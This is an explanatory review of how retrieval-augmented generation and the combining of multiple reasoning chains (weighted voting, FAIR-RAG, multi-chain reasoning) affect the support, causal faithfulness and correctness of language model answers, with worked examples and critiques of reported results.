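# Retrieved evidence and combined reasoning chains as ways to make language model answers more faithful

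## What a faithful answer is, and the two ways of getting one

A large language model writes text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text so far and from patterns stored in its numerical weights during training. It can answer questions on almost any subject, but its false or unsupported answers are as fluent as its good ones. Two families of methods try to make the answers more faithful without changing what the model learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The other family samples several written lines of reasoning from the model and combines them into one answer, in the simplest case by a vote. Researchers use "faithful" in at least three senses, and a method that improves an answer in one sense may not improve it in another.

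### Support, causal faithfulness and correctness

Suppose someone asks a model what dose of immediate-release zolpidem, a sleeping pill, a doctor should first prescribe to a woman. The model has a leaflet from 2012 in its input, answers 10 mg and cites the leaflet. The answer matches the leaflet but is wrong. In January 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called for lower doses because new data showed that blood levels the next morning could be high enough to impair driving (FDA, *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs*, 2013). The dose for women fell from 10 mg to 5 mg, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *FDA recommends lower dose for common sleeping pills that treat insomnia*. The FDA's updated label allows either dose for men, so the same answer could have been correct for a male patient.

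The answer has support, which means that the evidence in the model's input or citation backs what it says. It lacks correctness, which means being true regardless of the evidence. An explanation or citation has causal faithfulness if it reflects what led the model to its answer. The model may have taken the 10 mg from the leaflet, or it may have recalled the old dose from its parametric memory (what it can state from its trained weights, without any document) and cited the leaflet because it matched. The reader can't tell which happened, because the answer would be worded the same way in both cases.

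Small changes to the example show that each property can hold without the other two. Suppose the old leaflet also covers the extended-release tablet and gives its former dose of 12.5 mg.

| What the model does | Support | Causal faithfulness | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes 10 mg from the old leaflet and cites it | yes | yes | no |
| Recalls 10 mg from training, cites the old leaflet without having used it | yes | no | no |
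| Takes 12.5 mg from the line on the wrong tablet and cites the leaflet | no | yes | no |
| Recalls 5 mg from training, cites the old leaflet without having used it | no | no | yes |
| Takes 5 mg from the updated label and cites it | yes | yes | yes |

In research on summarisation, a summary is usually called "faithful" if the source text supports what it says. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and mark everything the articles did not support. More than 70% of the summaries contained such material. Unsupported material can still be true. One summary dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which is correct but not stated in the article. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and defend it because background knowledge can improve a summary, though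 they note that researchers disagree. But such additions call for caution, since over 90% of the material added from outside the articles was wrong, at least with the models of 2020.

Work on explaining models uses the same word for causal faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. The judge would be better off with a visibly bad explanation. They also argue that people cannot assess causal faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model's reasoning would not need one. Testing it requires an intervention, such as altering a document and checking whether the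 answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to pass every such test and want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree.

Both uses of "faithful" apply to citations, where the terms become more confusing. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation "correct" if the document supports the answer, and "faithful" if it also reflects what the model used. By these definitions, a false answer can have a correct citation, as the 10 mg answer does. A true answer can also have an unfaithful citation. In their example, a model answers from parametric memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then attaches a document that appears to agree, which they call post-rationalisation. The document may state that Berlin is the capital or merely mention the city's nightlife.

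### Retrieval-augmented generation

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, proposed RAG to fix three weaknesses of parametric memory. Models could not reliably access the facts stored in their weights, could not show the source of a statement, and were hard to update. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of newer retrieval systems, point out that this memory is fixed after training and that models tend to invent facts when a question is recent or obscure. A model trained before 2013 would need more training to learn the new zolpidem dose. With retrieval, someone only has to replace the leaflet, but if nobody does, the model will repeat the old dose and cite the outdated leaflet.

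Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, or chunks, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Wallat and colleagues used chunks of 100 tokens with the page title in front. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, used 300 tokens, and *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) used 1,200. Neighbouring chunks often overlap by 50 or 100 tokens so that a sentence on the boundary stays whole in one of them. A bad split can put "women" in one chunk and "5 mg" in the next. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore checks whether the right answer survives the splitting before any search runs. Some models can now take in whole books, but *ChunkRank* (2026) notes that cost still grows with the length of the input, and Mishra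 and colleagues note that models often miss relevant material in the middle of a long input.

When a question arrives, the system usually searches the chunks by keyword, by embedding, or both. Keyword search, most often with a formula called BM25, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question. Rare words count for more, and the formula adjusts for length so that long chunks don't score higher just for being long. Embedding search, also called dense retrieval, uses a neural network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, which are lists of numbers. It converts the question and every chunk into vectors and returns the chunks whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's. Embedding search can match "sleeping pill" to "hypnotic", but keyword search is better with exact names, which an embedding may blur, as *DeclineCraft* (2026) observes. The two methods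 return rather different results. In a test on scientific documents in *SciRet* (2026), their top-ten lists had an average overlap of 0.213 (shared results divided by all results in either list), or three or four documents in common.

Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the lists. *DeclineCraft* takes the top 20 chunks from each and applies reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a chunk the score

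$$\sum_{l} \frac{1}{60 + r_l}$$

where $r_l$ is the chunk's rank in list $l$. The formula uses ranks only, so the two searches need no common scale. It also favours agreement heavily. A chunk that comes last in both lists of 20 scores 2/80, or 0.025, and beats a chunk that comes first in one list and is absent from the other, at 1/61, or about 0.016.

A slower model, called a reranker, then often reorders the best candidates. Embedding search computes the vectors of the chunks in advance, without knowing the question. A cross-encoder reranker reads the question and one chunk together and scores the pair, which *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) describes as giving more accurate rankings. It has to run once for every pair, so it can only handle a short list. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations*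 (2026) concludes that the first search should be fast and miss as little as possible, since the reranker does most of the sorting, and it recommends BM25 for that first search. Splitting the work this way is sensible, but the case for BM25 is weaker, because the evaluation drew its list of relevant passages from BM25's own top 100 and so could not penalise BM25 for relevant passages it missed.

Finally, the system places the surviving chunks, often five, in the model's prompt beside the question, and the model writes its answer. The instructions in the prompt can affect that answer. Elchafei and colleagues tested three models on medical sub-questions with a strict instruction to use only the retrieved text, with a looser one that also let the models draw on memory, and with no documents. In 38.1% of cases, the retrieved text corrected an answer that the model got wrong without it. In 28.4%,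 the strict mode failed where a mode with access to memory succeeded. They read this as models overriding good evidence, though the same pattern would appear if the passages lacked the answer. On one question about the descent of an Ottoman Grand Vizier, GPT-4o mini gave the right answer (Serb) without documents and a wrong one (Bosnian) with them.

### Reasoning chains and self-consistency

A reasoning chain is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. For example, if a problem says that a car park has 3 cars and 2 more arrive, a model with a suitable prompt writes that there were 3 cars, that 2 more came and that 3 + 2 = 5, before answering 5. Writing out the steps improves results on problems with several steps, but an early mistake can make the final answer wrong.

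Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many chains and keeping the most frequent final answer. Ordinary "greedy" decoding picks the likeliest token at every step and yields a single chain. Sampling picks tokens with some randomness, so repeated runs take different routes. If chain $i$ of $N$ ends in answer $a_i$, self-consistency returns

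$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the chain's answer equals $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $a$. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, one by subtracting both stretches from 60 and the other by locating the second stop at mile 45.

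The method assumes that correct chains tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones reach different answers. Suppose each chain has a 40% chance of being right. If the other 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer will almost always win a vote of 40 chains. If the 60% all goes to one wrong answer, as happens when a model's errors share a cause, that answer will usually win, and adding more chains makes it more likely to win.

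On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4% with 40 sampled chains. PaLM-540B is now an old model, but another result from the same experiments is still relevant to later methods. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for the chain gave 74.1%, no better than counting votes equally. The model assigned similar probabilities to good and bad chains, so a useful weight would have to come from something other than those probabilities.

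Voting is meant only to select a correct answer. It does not test whether any document supports that answer, and the winning chain may not describe how the model reached it. Wallat and colleagues cite earlier work in which models relied heavily on their chains for some tasks and wrote them after the fact for others. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could extend to free text if there were a way to tell whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

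### Entailment models

An entailment model, or natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier for that kind of judgement. It takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first supports the second, contradicts it or is neutral. Given the 2012 leaflet, it should classify the claim that a woman's first dose is 10 mg as supported, the same claim with 5 mg as contradicted, and a claim about the drug's price as neutral. Elchafei and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of support to get a single score. A score near zero can mean either that the passage is irrelevant to the claim or that the classifier gives substantial and similar probabilities to support and contradiction.

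Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores tracked human judgements of support better than ROUGE, which counts shared words, or BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings. But an entailment model needs a complete claim to check. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a citation is attached to the single word "tallest", while the full claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Even a perfect entailment model would pass the 10 mg answer, because it compares the claim only with the leaflet and not with the dose that doctors now use or the language model's reasons for its answer.

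### Why systems join the two

Sampling more chains cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. When Wang and colleagues tested PaLM-540B without documents on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, voting raised exact-match accuracy only from 28.9% to 33.8%. Chains can also reach a right answer through false facts. In one sampled chain, the model correctly answered that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but both population figures it used were slightly wrong. Wang and colleagues ended their paper by calling for better grounding of the chains.

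Retrieval can supply the facts, but some systems search only once, before any reasoning, and then answer once. Mishra and colleagues point out that such a system cannot fetch a document whose relevance only becomes clear halfway through the problem, and cannot recover if the first passages are poor. With several reasoning chains, a system can use the passages in different ways and has more chances to search. It must then choose among the chains, and a plain vote gives a chain that contradicts the passages the same weight as one that follows from them.

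## Rethinking with retrieval: weighting each chain by the evidence for it

One remedy is to weight each chain's vote by the evidence for it. He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *Rethinking with Retrieval*, did this for GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, without training it further. They had noticed that GPT-3 sometimes took a sensible approach to a question but got a fact wrong. Asked whether Lil Jon's top-ranked Billboard song was a collaboration with a member of The Lox, a rap trio, GPT-3 named a song and checked who performed on it, but it named "Get Low" instead of "Yeah". A search on each fact might catch such mistakes. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for this evidence. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared confidence-weighted votes with the plain vote in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none did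 better after correction for the number of tests.

### From sentences to a weighted vote

GPT-3 first writes ten chains for a question, each an explanation followed by an answer. (For yes/no questions, He and colleagues used nine, because odd numbers tended to give better votes.) Software then takes every sentence of every explanation and runs a BM25 search on Wikipedia with it. From the top ten paragraphs it keeps the one whose embedding is closest to the sentence's. An entailment model reads that paragraph and estimates how likely it is to support the sentence and how likely it is to contradict it. These numbers give each chain $R_i$ a score $f(R_i)$, and the method returns the answer with the highest total:

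$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)\, f(R_i)$$

If every chain scored 1, this method would be the same as self-consistency. The retrieved paragraphs only affect which of GPT-3's finished answers is chosen. Unlike in ordinary RAG, they are never added to the model's input.

He and colleagues used three scoring functions for different tasks. For questions checked against Wikipedia paragraphs, the score was

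$$f(R) = \sum_{s \in S} \big[\, M(s)\,\mathbb{1}(M(s) > 0.5) + E(s)\,\mathbb{1}(M(s) < 0.5) - C(s) \,\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of factual sentences in the chain. $M(s)$ is the similarity between the embeddings of the sentence and its paragraph, $E(s)$ is the entailment model's score for support, and $C(s)$ is its score for contradiction. A sentence whose similarity is above the threshold of 0.5 earns that similarity. Below the threshold, it earns its support score instead. The function subtracts the contradiction score in either case.

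The paper's running example is "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", with three possible chains. Chain 1 puts Aristotle's death in 2000 and the first laptop in 1980, and answers yes. Chain 2 puts his death in 322 BC but the first laptop in 2000, and answers no. Chain 3 gets both dates right and also answers no. Ideally, the search would return one paragraph with Aristotle's dates and another that dates the first laptop to 1980. The paper gives no scores for these sentences, so the numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

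| Sentence | Similarity | Support | Contradiction | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aristotle died in 2000 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| Aristotle died in 322 BC | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| The first laptop was invented in 1980 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| The first laptop was invented in 2000 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.97 | −0.19 |

Chain 1 scores −0.28 + 0.79 = 0.51, chain 2 scores 0.74 − 0.19 = 0.55, and chain 3 scores 0.74 + 0.79 = 1.53. "No" therefore beats "yes" by 2.08 to 0.51. A plain vote would also have returned "no", by two to one.

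The weights can correct the answer when most chains are wrong. If GPT-3 had written chain 1 twice and chain 3 once, a plain vote would have returned "yes", but the weighted vote would have returned "no" by 1.53 to 1.02. With four copies of chain 1 and one of chain 3, "yes" would have won the weighted vote by 2.04 to 1.53. Chain 1 keeps a positive weight because its sentence about the laptop is true, so enough copies of it can outvote a chain with no errors.

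### How a false sentence can score well

Once a sentence passes the similarity threshold, its support score no longer counts. A sentence with a similarity of 0.75 and no contradiction scores 0.75 whether the paragraph proves it or merely covers the same subject. Only a contradiction can lower the score, and a paragraph that doesn't mention the disputed fact is unlikely to contradict the sentence.

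GPT-3's mistake about Lil Jon is the sort of sentence that could benefit. A search for "Lil Jon's top ranked Billboard song was 'Get Low' with the East Side Boyz" could easily return a paragraph about "Get Low". That paragraph would share the song, the artist and the band with the sentence, and it would have no reason to mention whether another of his songs ranked higher. Suppose the similarity is 0.78, the support 0.03 and the contradiction 0.05. The false sentence then scores 0.73. Now suppose that another chain correctly names "Yeah", and that its best paragraph supports the claim in rather different words, with a similarity of 0.60, support of 0.90 and contradiction of 0.02. The true sentence scores 0.58. (These numbers are invented too.)

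The mix-up would not change the answer to the original question, because no member of The Lox performed on either song, but the system would return a correct "no" with a false explanation. If the question had been whether Usher performed on Lil Jon's top-ranked song, the false sentence would have led to a wrong "no" and could have outweighed the true sentence.

Oddly, the threshold can also lower a sentence's score when its similarity rises. A sentence with a support of 0.98 scores 0.98 at a similarity of 0.49, but only 0.51 at a similarity of 0.51. The function also adds up the sentence scores without dividing by the number of sentences, so a chain can gain weight from true remarks that don't help answer the question. If chain 1 added that Aristotle was a Greek philosopher, with a similarity of 0.80 and no contradiction, its score would rise from 0.51 to 1.31, and two copies of it would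 then be enough to beat the correct chain.

He and colleagues included similarity to make up for weak support scores when the search returned imperfect paragraphs. When they had better paragraphs, they left it out and counted only support scores of at least 0.6 and contradiction scores of at least 0.99. The "Get Low" sentence would score zero under that rule. For questions about dates, they added similarity and support but ignored contradiction, because the entailment model's contradiction scores were unreliable for sentences that software had built from a database. A false date therefore lowers a chain's support but adds no penalty for contradiction.

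### What the weighting gained

He and colleagues tested on 229 commonsense questions from StrategyQA, a dataset that Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* and built from questions that leave the reasoning steps implicit. They also used 1,200 true-or-false statements about tables from Wikipedia and 169 questions about time. GPT-3's prompt included a worked example of a time question, which asked who governed Oregon when the film *Shanghai Noon* came out. The evidence for the time questions came from Wikidata, a database of facts. The evidence for the statements came from the tables themselves and from two databases of relations between words.

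| Task | Questions | One chain | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Questions gained over the plain vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense | 229 | 65.94% | 73.36% | 77.73% | 10 |
| Time | 169 | 33.14% | 37.28% | 39.05% | 3 |
| Tables | 1,200 | 83.33% | 84.00% | 84.83% | 10 |

The commonsense gain is the most promising, but He and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Whether chance could explain the net gain of ten answers depends on how many the weights corrected and how many they spoiled. If they corrected ten and spoiled none, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.002 on a two-sided sign test). If they corrected twenty and spoiled ten, chance would be harder to rule out (p = 0.10). The gain on time questions is too small to distinguish from chance, since even three answers corrected and none spoiled would give p = 0.25 on the same test.

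On the statements about tables, outside knowledge contributed almost nothing. Weighting by the tables alone gave 84.75% accuracy, and adding the word databases brought one more correct answer out of 1,200. GPT-3 already had each table in its prompt, so nearly all of the gain came from checking its chains against the prompt's own text. With the word databases alone, accuracy fell to 79.92%, about 49 fewer correct answers than the plain vote.

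Poor evidence lowered accuracy even more on the commonsense questions. When He and colleagues replaced BM25 with DPR, a form of embedding search, accuracy fell from 77.73% to 58.52%. With DPR, the method answered 34 fewer questions correctly than the plain vote, and only one more than GPT-3 with no examples or reasoning steps. Using both searches gave 77.29%. Because the test answers were not public, they chose BM25 on the same 229 questions that they report, so the 77.73% may be slightly too high.

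The choice of search terms also mattered. When He and colleagues searched with the original question and left the rest of the method unchanged, accuracy on the commonsense questions fell to 73.36%, the same as the plain vote. On the questions about time, it was 36.69%, one fewer correct answer than the plain vote.

The Oregon question suggests why searching by step helps. The governor's name is not in the question, but it is in a chain that answers it, so a search on a sentence from the chain can find the page about John Kitzhaber and his years in office. However, a search on a false sentence can miss the page that would show the error. Searching on a sentence about "Get Low" will tend to find pages about "Get Low", although the page needed may be the one about "Yeah".

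Checking facts one at a time also leaves the reasoning between them largely unchecked. When asked whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan, GPT-3 gave the mountain's height as 3,776 metres and the sea's depth as about 3,741 metres. Both figures are close to the reference facts, but GPT-3 concluded that the top would not stick out. A search can support both numbers without showing that the conclusion does not follow from them.

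### Whether the explanations became more faithful

He and colleagues also report that their method raised the faithfulness score of explanations from 38.73% to 54.54%. An entailment model produces this score by comparing the facts in an explanation with evidence paragraphs, so it measures what this report calls support. It cannot show whether GPT-3 used those facts to reach its answer.

For this test, He and colleagues used the Wikipedia paragraphs that Geva and colleagues had supplied for each step of each StrategyQA question. A system in ordinary use would have to retrieve its own evidence. Using retrieved paragraphs lowered the weighted vote's accuracy by a fairly small amount, from 79.91% to 77.73%, a gap of five questions. But He and colleagues give no faithfulness score for retrieved paragraphs, and a weaker match between evidence and question could affect faithfulness more than accuracy.

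A single chain from GPT-3 scored 38.73%. Returning the best-supported of the sampled chains raised the score to 50.02%. He and colleagues then tried two ways of improving that chain. Fact selection replaced each of its facts with the best-supported sentence on the same topic from any chain, and scored 54.11%. (Multi-chain reasoning, a later method, also draws on several chains, but through a second language model that is given all of them.) Fact generation wrote new facts from the evidence paragraphs. It generated questions about the names in the chain, used a question-answering model called UnifiedQA to find the answers in the paragraphs, and turned the answers into sentences. Fact generation scored 54.54%.

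Some of that rise follows from the design of the test. The system chose its sentences using scores from an entailment model that Nie and colleagues released in 2020, and the final measurement used an entailment model from the same source. If the model wrongly classifies a certain kind of sentence as supported, the system will tend to pick such sentences, and they will then score well in the final measurement. Picking the highest of nine scores would also raise the average, even if the scores were partly random. A different entailment model or human readers could have shown how much of the gain was real, but He and colleagues report neither check. They also give no faithfulness score for the chains that a plain vote would choose.

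The accuracy results are somewhat reassuring because they do not depend on the classifier. Accuracy rose from 65.94% with one chain to 76.86% with the best-supported chain, and to 78.60% with either way of improving it. Better facts probably contributed, but evidence does not account for the whole rise, because a plain vote over several chains already reached 73.36%.

The versions with improved facts have a better claim to causal faithfulness than the weighted vote. Scoring a finished chain cannot change how GPT-3 arrived at its answer, and a chain that GPT-3 wrote to justify a guess could still score well. With fact selection and fact generation, UnifiedQA reads the facts before giving the final answer. Its accuracy was 58.95% without any facts, 78.60% with the generated facts and 90.83% with the correct facts from the dataset. Changing the facts in this way resembles the kind of intervention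 that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. The results indicate that many of UnifiedQA's answers depended on the facts in its input, but they do not show which answers did.

### Checking the evidence before answering

The weighted vote can choose only among answers that GPT-3 gave before any search. If all nine chains answer "yes", then "yes" wins even if Wikipedia contradicts it. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) instead checks the evidence before an answer is written. The system splits a question into up to four searches, discards irrelevant results and compares the rest with a checklist of facts that the answer requires. If some are missing, it writes new searches for them, for up to three rounds. A model then writes the answer, instructed to use only the evidence and to cite a source for every claim.

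One example task is to compare the architecture of the building that houses the *Mona Lisa* with that of the London museum that houses the Rosetta Stone. The first round identifies the Louvre and the British Museum. The checklist still lacks their architectural styles, so the second round searches for each building by name. "Rethinking with Retrieval" could make similar searches only if GPT-3 had already named the buildings in one of its chains.

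On 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, FAIR-RAG's answers had an F1 score of 0.453, where F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1. The best earlier system, Iter-Retgen, which searches again using its previous output, scored 0.370. That version of FAIR-RAG used larger models for some steps, but it scored 0.447 with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as Iter-Retgen. FAIR-RAG scored 0.398 with a single round, so repeated searching explains only part of its advantage. Two rounds gave 0.447, and a third used even more computation without improving F1.

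The advantage was less consistent when Aghajani Asl and colleagues used a language model to judge whether answers meant the same as the reference. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that need several facts, 45.0% of answers from three-round FAIR-RAG with the 8-billion-parameter model matched by this measure, compared with 48.8% from IRCoT, an older method that searches between reasoning steps. FAIR-RAG had a higher F1, at 0.305 against 0.085 for IRCoT, but F1 penalises extra words, so some of that lead may reflect shorter answers.

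The evidence check often failed. Another language model graded the check's decisions about whether the evidence was sufficient, and rated 83.2% correct on MuSiQue, a third set of multi-step questions, but only 54.4% on the simpler TriviaQA. Aghajani Asl and colleagues traced 24.5% of 200 wrong answers to the evidence check, which sometimes stopped the search too early, and 32.5% to failed retrieval. In another 31.0%, the model had the right evidence but still gave a flawed answer.

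FAIR-RAG's main results compare answers with reference answers and do not measure whether the retrieved evidence supports them, although its full title includes the word "faithful". *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that search systems trained only to give correct answers did not always reason consistently with what they retrieved, and it added measures of faithfulness to the training reward.

*Reason and Verify* (Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot, 2026) describes a system for biomedical questions that checks the evidence both before and after answering. It first measures how many of the question's words appear in the retrieved passages and uses a reranker to score the passages' relevance. If either score is too low, GPT-4o rewrites the search, which happened for about 8% of questions in one dataset and 12% in the other. Llama 3, again with 8 billion parameters, then writes an answer and a rationale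 that cites passages for each part of the argument.

Adding the rationale to ordinary RAG raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.8% on BioASQ, a set of 618 yes/no questions, and from 70.0% to 73.0% on 500 questions from PubMedQA. Adding reranking and carefully chosen examples raised accuracy on BioASQ to 89.1% but lowered it on PubMedQA to 71.0%. Khan and colleagues report single results without significance tests and advise caution about the size of the gains. They also prompt the model to answer from its own knowledge if the documents are not useful, so a correct answer may not have come from the documents.

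After the system answers, GPT-4o labels each statement in the rationale with one of eight categories, four of them "correct". The labels never change the answer, so this check cannot have contributed to the gains. The faithfulness score is the share of statements with a "correct" label, but one of those labels covers true conclusions that get no support from the cited documents. A rationale that gave the right dose of zolpidem but cited a leaflet about another drug would therefore count as faithful.

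Khan and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of two human annotators on only four examples. GPT-4o gave an average faithfulness score of 0.94, while the annotators gave 0.85 and 0.65. For one rationale, the annotators gave 0.75 and 0.30, and GPT-4o gave 0.93.

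## Multi-chain reasoning: a second model reads all the chains

The weighted vote in "Rethinking with Retrieval" picks an answer and discards the chains that reached a different one, even if they contain useful facts. In *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) gave all the chains to a second language model, the meta-reasoner, which writes a new explanation and answer. They call this multi-chain reasoning (MCR). They also objected that voting may produce no majority when a question has many possible answers, because every chain may end in a different one. Their other objection was that a vote gives the reader no single explanation, because the chains behind the winning answer may have reached it by different routes.

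### From five chains to one answer

Each chain alternates between sub-questions and searches. In one example from the paper, the task is to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The model first writes a sub-question about who directed the film. A Google search aimed at Wikipedia returns one snippet, and the model uses it to answer Xawery Żuławski. The model then writes a sub-question about who his mother is, and after another search it answers Małgorzata Braunek. The retrieved text can therefore influence a chain while the model is still writing it, whereas He and colleagues searched only after GPT-3 had finished.

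Yoran and colleagues generate five chains for each question, one by greedy decoding and four by sampling. Software then puts the sub-questions and intermediate answers from all five into a single list, which leaves out the retrieved snippets and any count of the chains' final answers. The meta-reasoner receives this list with the original question. Its prompt includes six to ten worked examples and an instruction to answer "Unknown" if it is unsure. In the main experiments, code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 era, both wrote the chains and did the meta-reasoning, with different prompts. The extra step adds fairly little computation, since it takes one call to the model, while every chain takes several.

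The paper's opening example asks whether Brad Peyton, who directed the earthquake film *San Andreas*, needed to know about seismology. Most of the three chains answer "no", so a vote returns "no". But one of the chains that ends in "no" also states that seismology is the study of earthquakes, a fact missing from the other two. Another describes *San Andreas*, and the third describes Peyton's work as a director and writer. The meta-reasoner puts these facts together and answers "yes", which matches the reference answer. (How much a director needs to know about seismology is debatable.)

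### Results against a vote

Yoran and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets. Three of them, StrategyQA, Fermi and QuaRTz, leave the reasoning steps implicit. Fermi questions require rough estimates, such as how many high fives LeBron James has exchanged, and QuaRTz has two-choice questions about cause and effect. The other four datasets make the steps explicit. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle have questions about facts that take several steps to find, such as Bamboogle's question about the top airspeed of the third fastest bird. In FEVEROUS, the model judges whether a claim with several parts is true.

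In the table, "one chain" is the greedy chain's own answer. "One chain, reread" is a meta-reasoner's answer when it sees only that chain, and "five chains, reread" is MCR. The oracle score comes from always picking the best of the five chains' answers.

| Dataset | Questions | One chain | Vote of five | One chain, reread | Five chains, reread | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
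| StrategyQA | 1,000 | 69.3 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 94.4 |
| Fermi | 286 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 65.1 |
| QuaRTz | 374 | 78.3 | 77.6 | 80.7 | 81.6 | 94.1 |
| HotpotQA | 500 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 500 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 | 67.9 | 77.5 |
| Bamboogle | 120 | 64.6 | 65.0 | 64.7 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| FEVEROUS | 500 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 88.0 |

The scores for the two-choice datasets (StrategyQA, QuaRTz and FEVEROUS) are percentages of correct answers. The scores for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Fermi scores depend on how close the estimate is to the correct answer in order of magnitude. An answer of "Unknown" gets half a point on two-choice questions and no points on the others.

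MCR beat the five-chain vote on all seven datasets, with gains ranging from 0.6 points on Fermi to 5.7 on HotpotQA. The smallest gains are weak evidence that MCR is better. The Fermi gain is less than the standard deviation between runs (0.8 points), and on Fermi's official test set the vote scored 39.8 to MCR's 39.7. On StrategyQA's test set, MCR led 72.5 to 71.4, a difference of about five questions out of 490.

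The gain on FEVEROUS depended on a prompt that made the explanations less complete. For a false claim, the meta-reasoner listed only the false parts and their corrections. When Yoran and colleagues had it list the true parts too, its accuracy fell from 69.4% to 66.4%, below the 67.9% achieved by voting. They suspect that repeating many true facts pushed the model towards answering "yes" on claims that were mostly true.

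MCR with five chains beat a vote among fifteen chains on every dataset except StrategyQA, where the vote scored 74.6. Yoran and colleagues also combined the two methods by running MCR three times on different sets of five chains and taking a vote among its three answers. This raised the StrategyQA score to 76.4 and beat the fifteen-chain vote on all seven datasets.

But an older result casts some doubt on how much these systems gain on StrategyQA. Wang and colleagues scored 73.4% with one chain and 79.8% with a vote of forty, using code-davinci-002 without any documents. Yoran and colleagues include these figures but warn against comparing them directly with their own, because the prompts and test questions differed. Still, a single chain without retrieval came close to MCR's 73.6%, so neither the searches nor the second reading is clearly necessary for good results on this dataset.

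### Rereading one chain or comparing five

MCR gives the model several chains to compare and a second attempt at the question with a new prompt. Either could contribute to its gain over the vote, and the single-chain test separates the two. On HotpotQA, the second attempt accounted for most of the gain. The vote scored 51.3, a meta-reasoner with one chain scored 56.4, and adding the other four chains raised the score only to 57.0. Rereading one chain also accounted for most of the gain on QuaRTz and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

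On StrategyQA, rereading beat the vote only with several chains. Rereading one chain scored 70.0 and rereading five scored 73.6, compared with 72.2 for the vote. On FEVEROUS, rereading one chain lowered accuracy slightly, from 66.0% to 65.1%, but rereading five raised it to 69.4%. The additional chains may have mattered more here because a chain that has missed one part of a complex claim is hard to repair without facts from elsewhere.

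Rereading one chain adds no new facts, so it is less obvious why it should help. On HotpotQA, part of the reason may be that the meta-reasoner's worked examples teach it to word its answers in a way that raises F1. That would not explain the gain on QuaRTz, where the model only chooses between two options.

The choice of worked examples mattered on HotpotQA. When Yoran and colleagues picked new random examples for both prompts, the single chain's own score rose from 50.2 to 54.3 and the vote's from 51.3 to 56.2. Rereading one chain scored 57.1, so its lead over the vote shrank from 5.1 points to 0.9. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from compensating for unlucky examples in the chain-writing prompt. On StrategyQA, rereading one chain still scored lower than the vote, at 68.2 compared with 71.0. Yoran and colleagues report that MCR remained the best method on both datasets.

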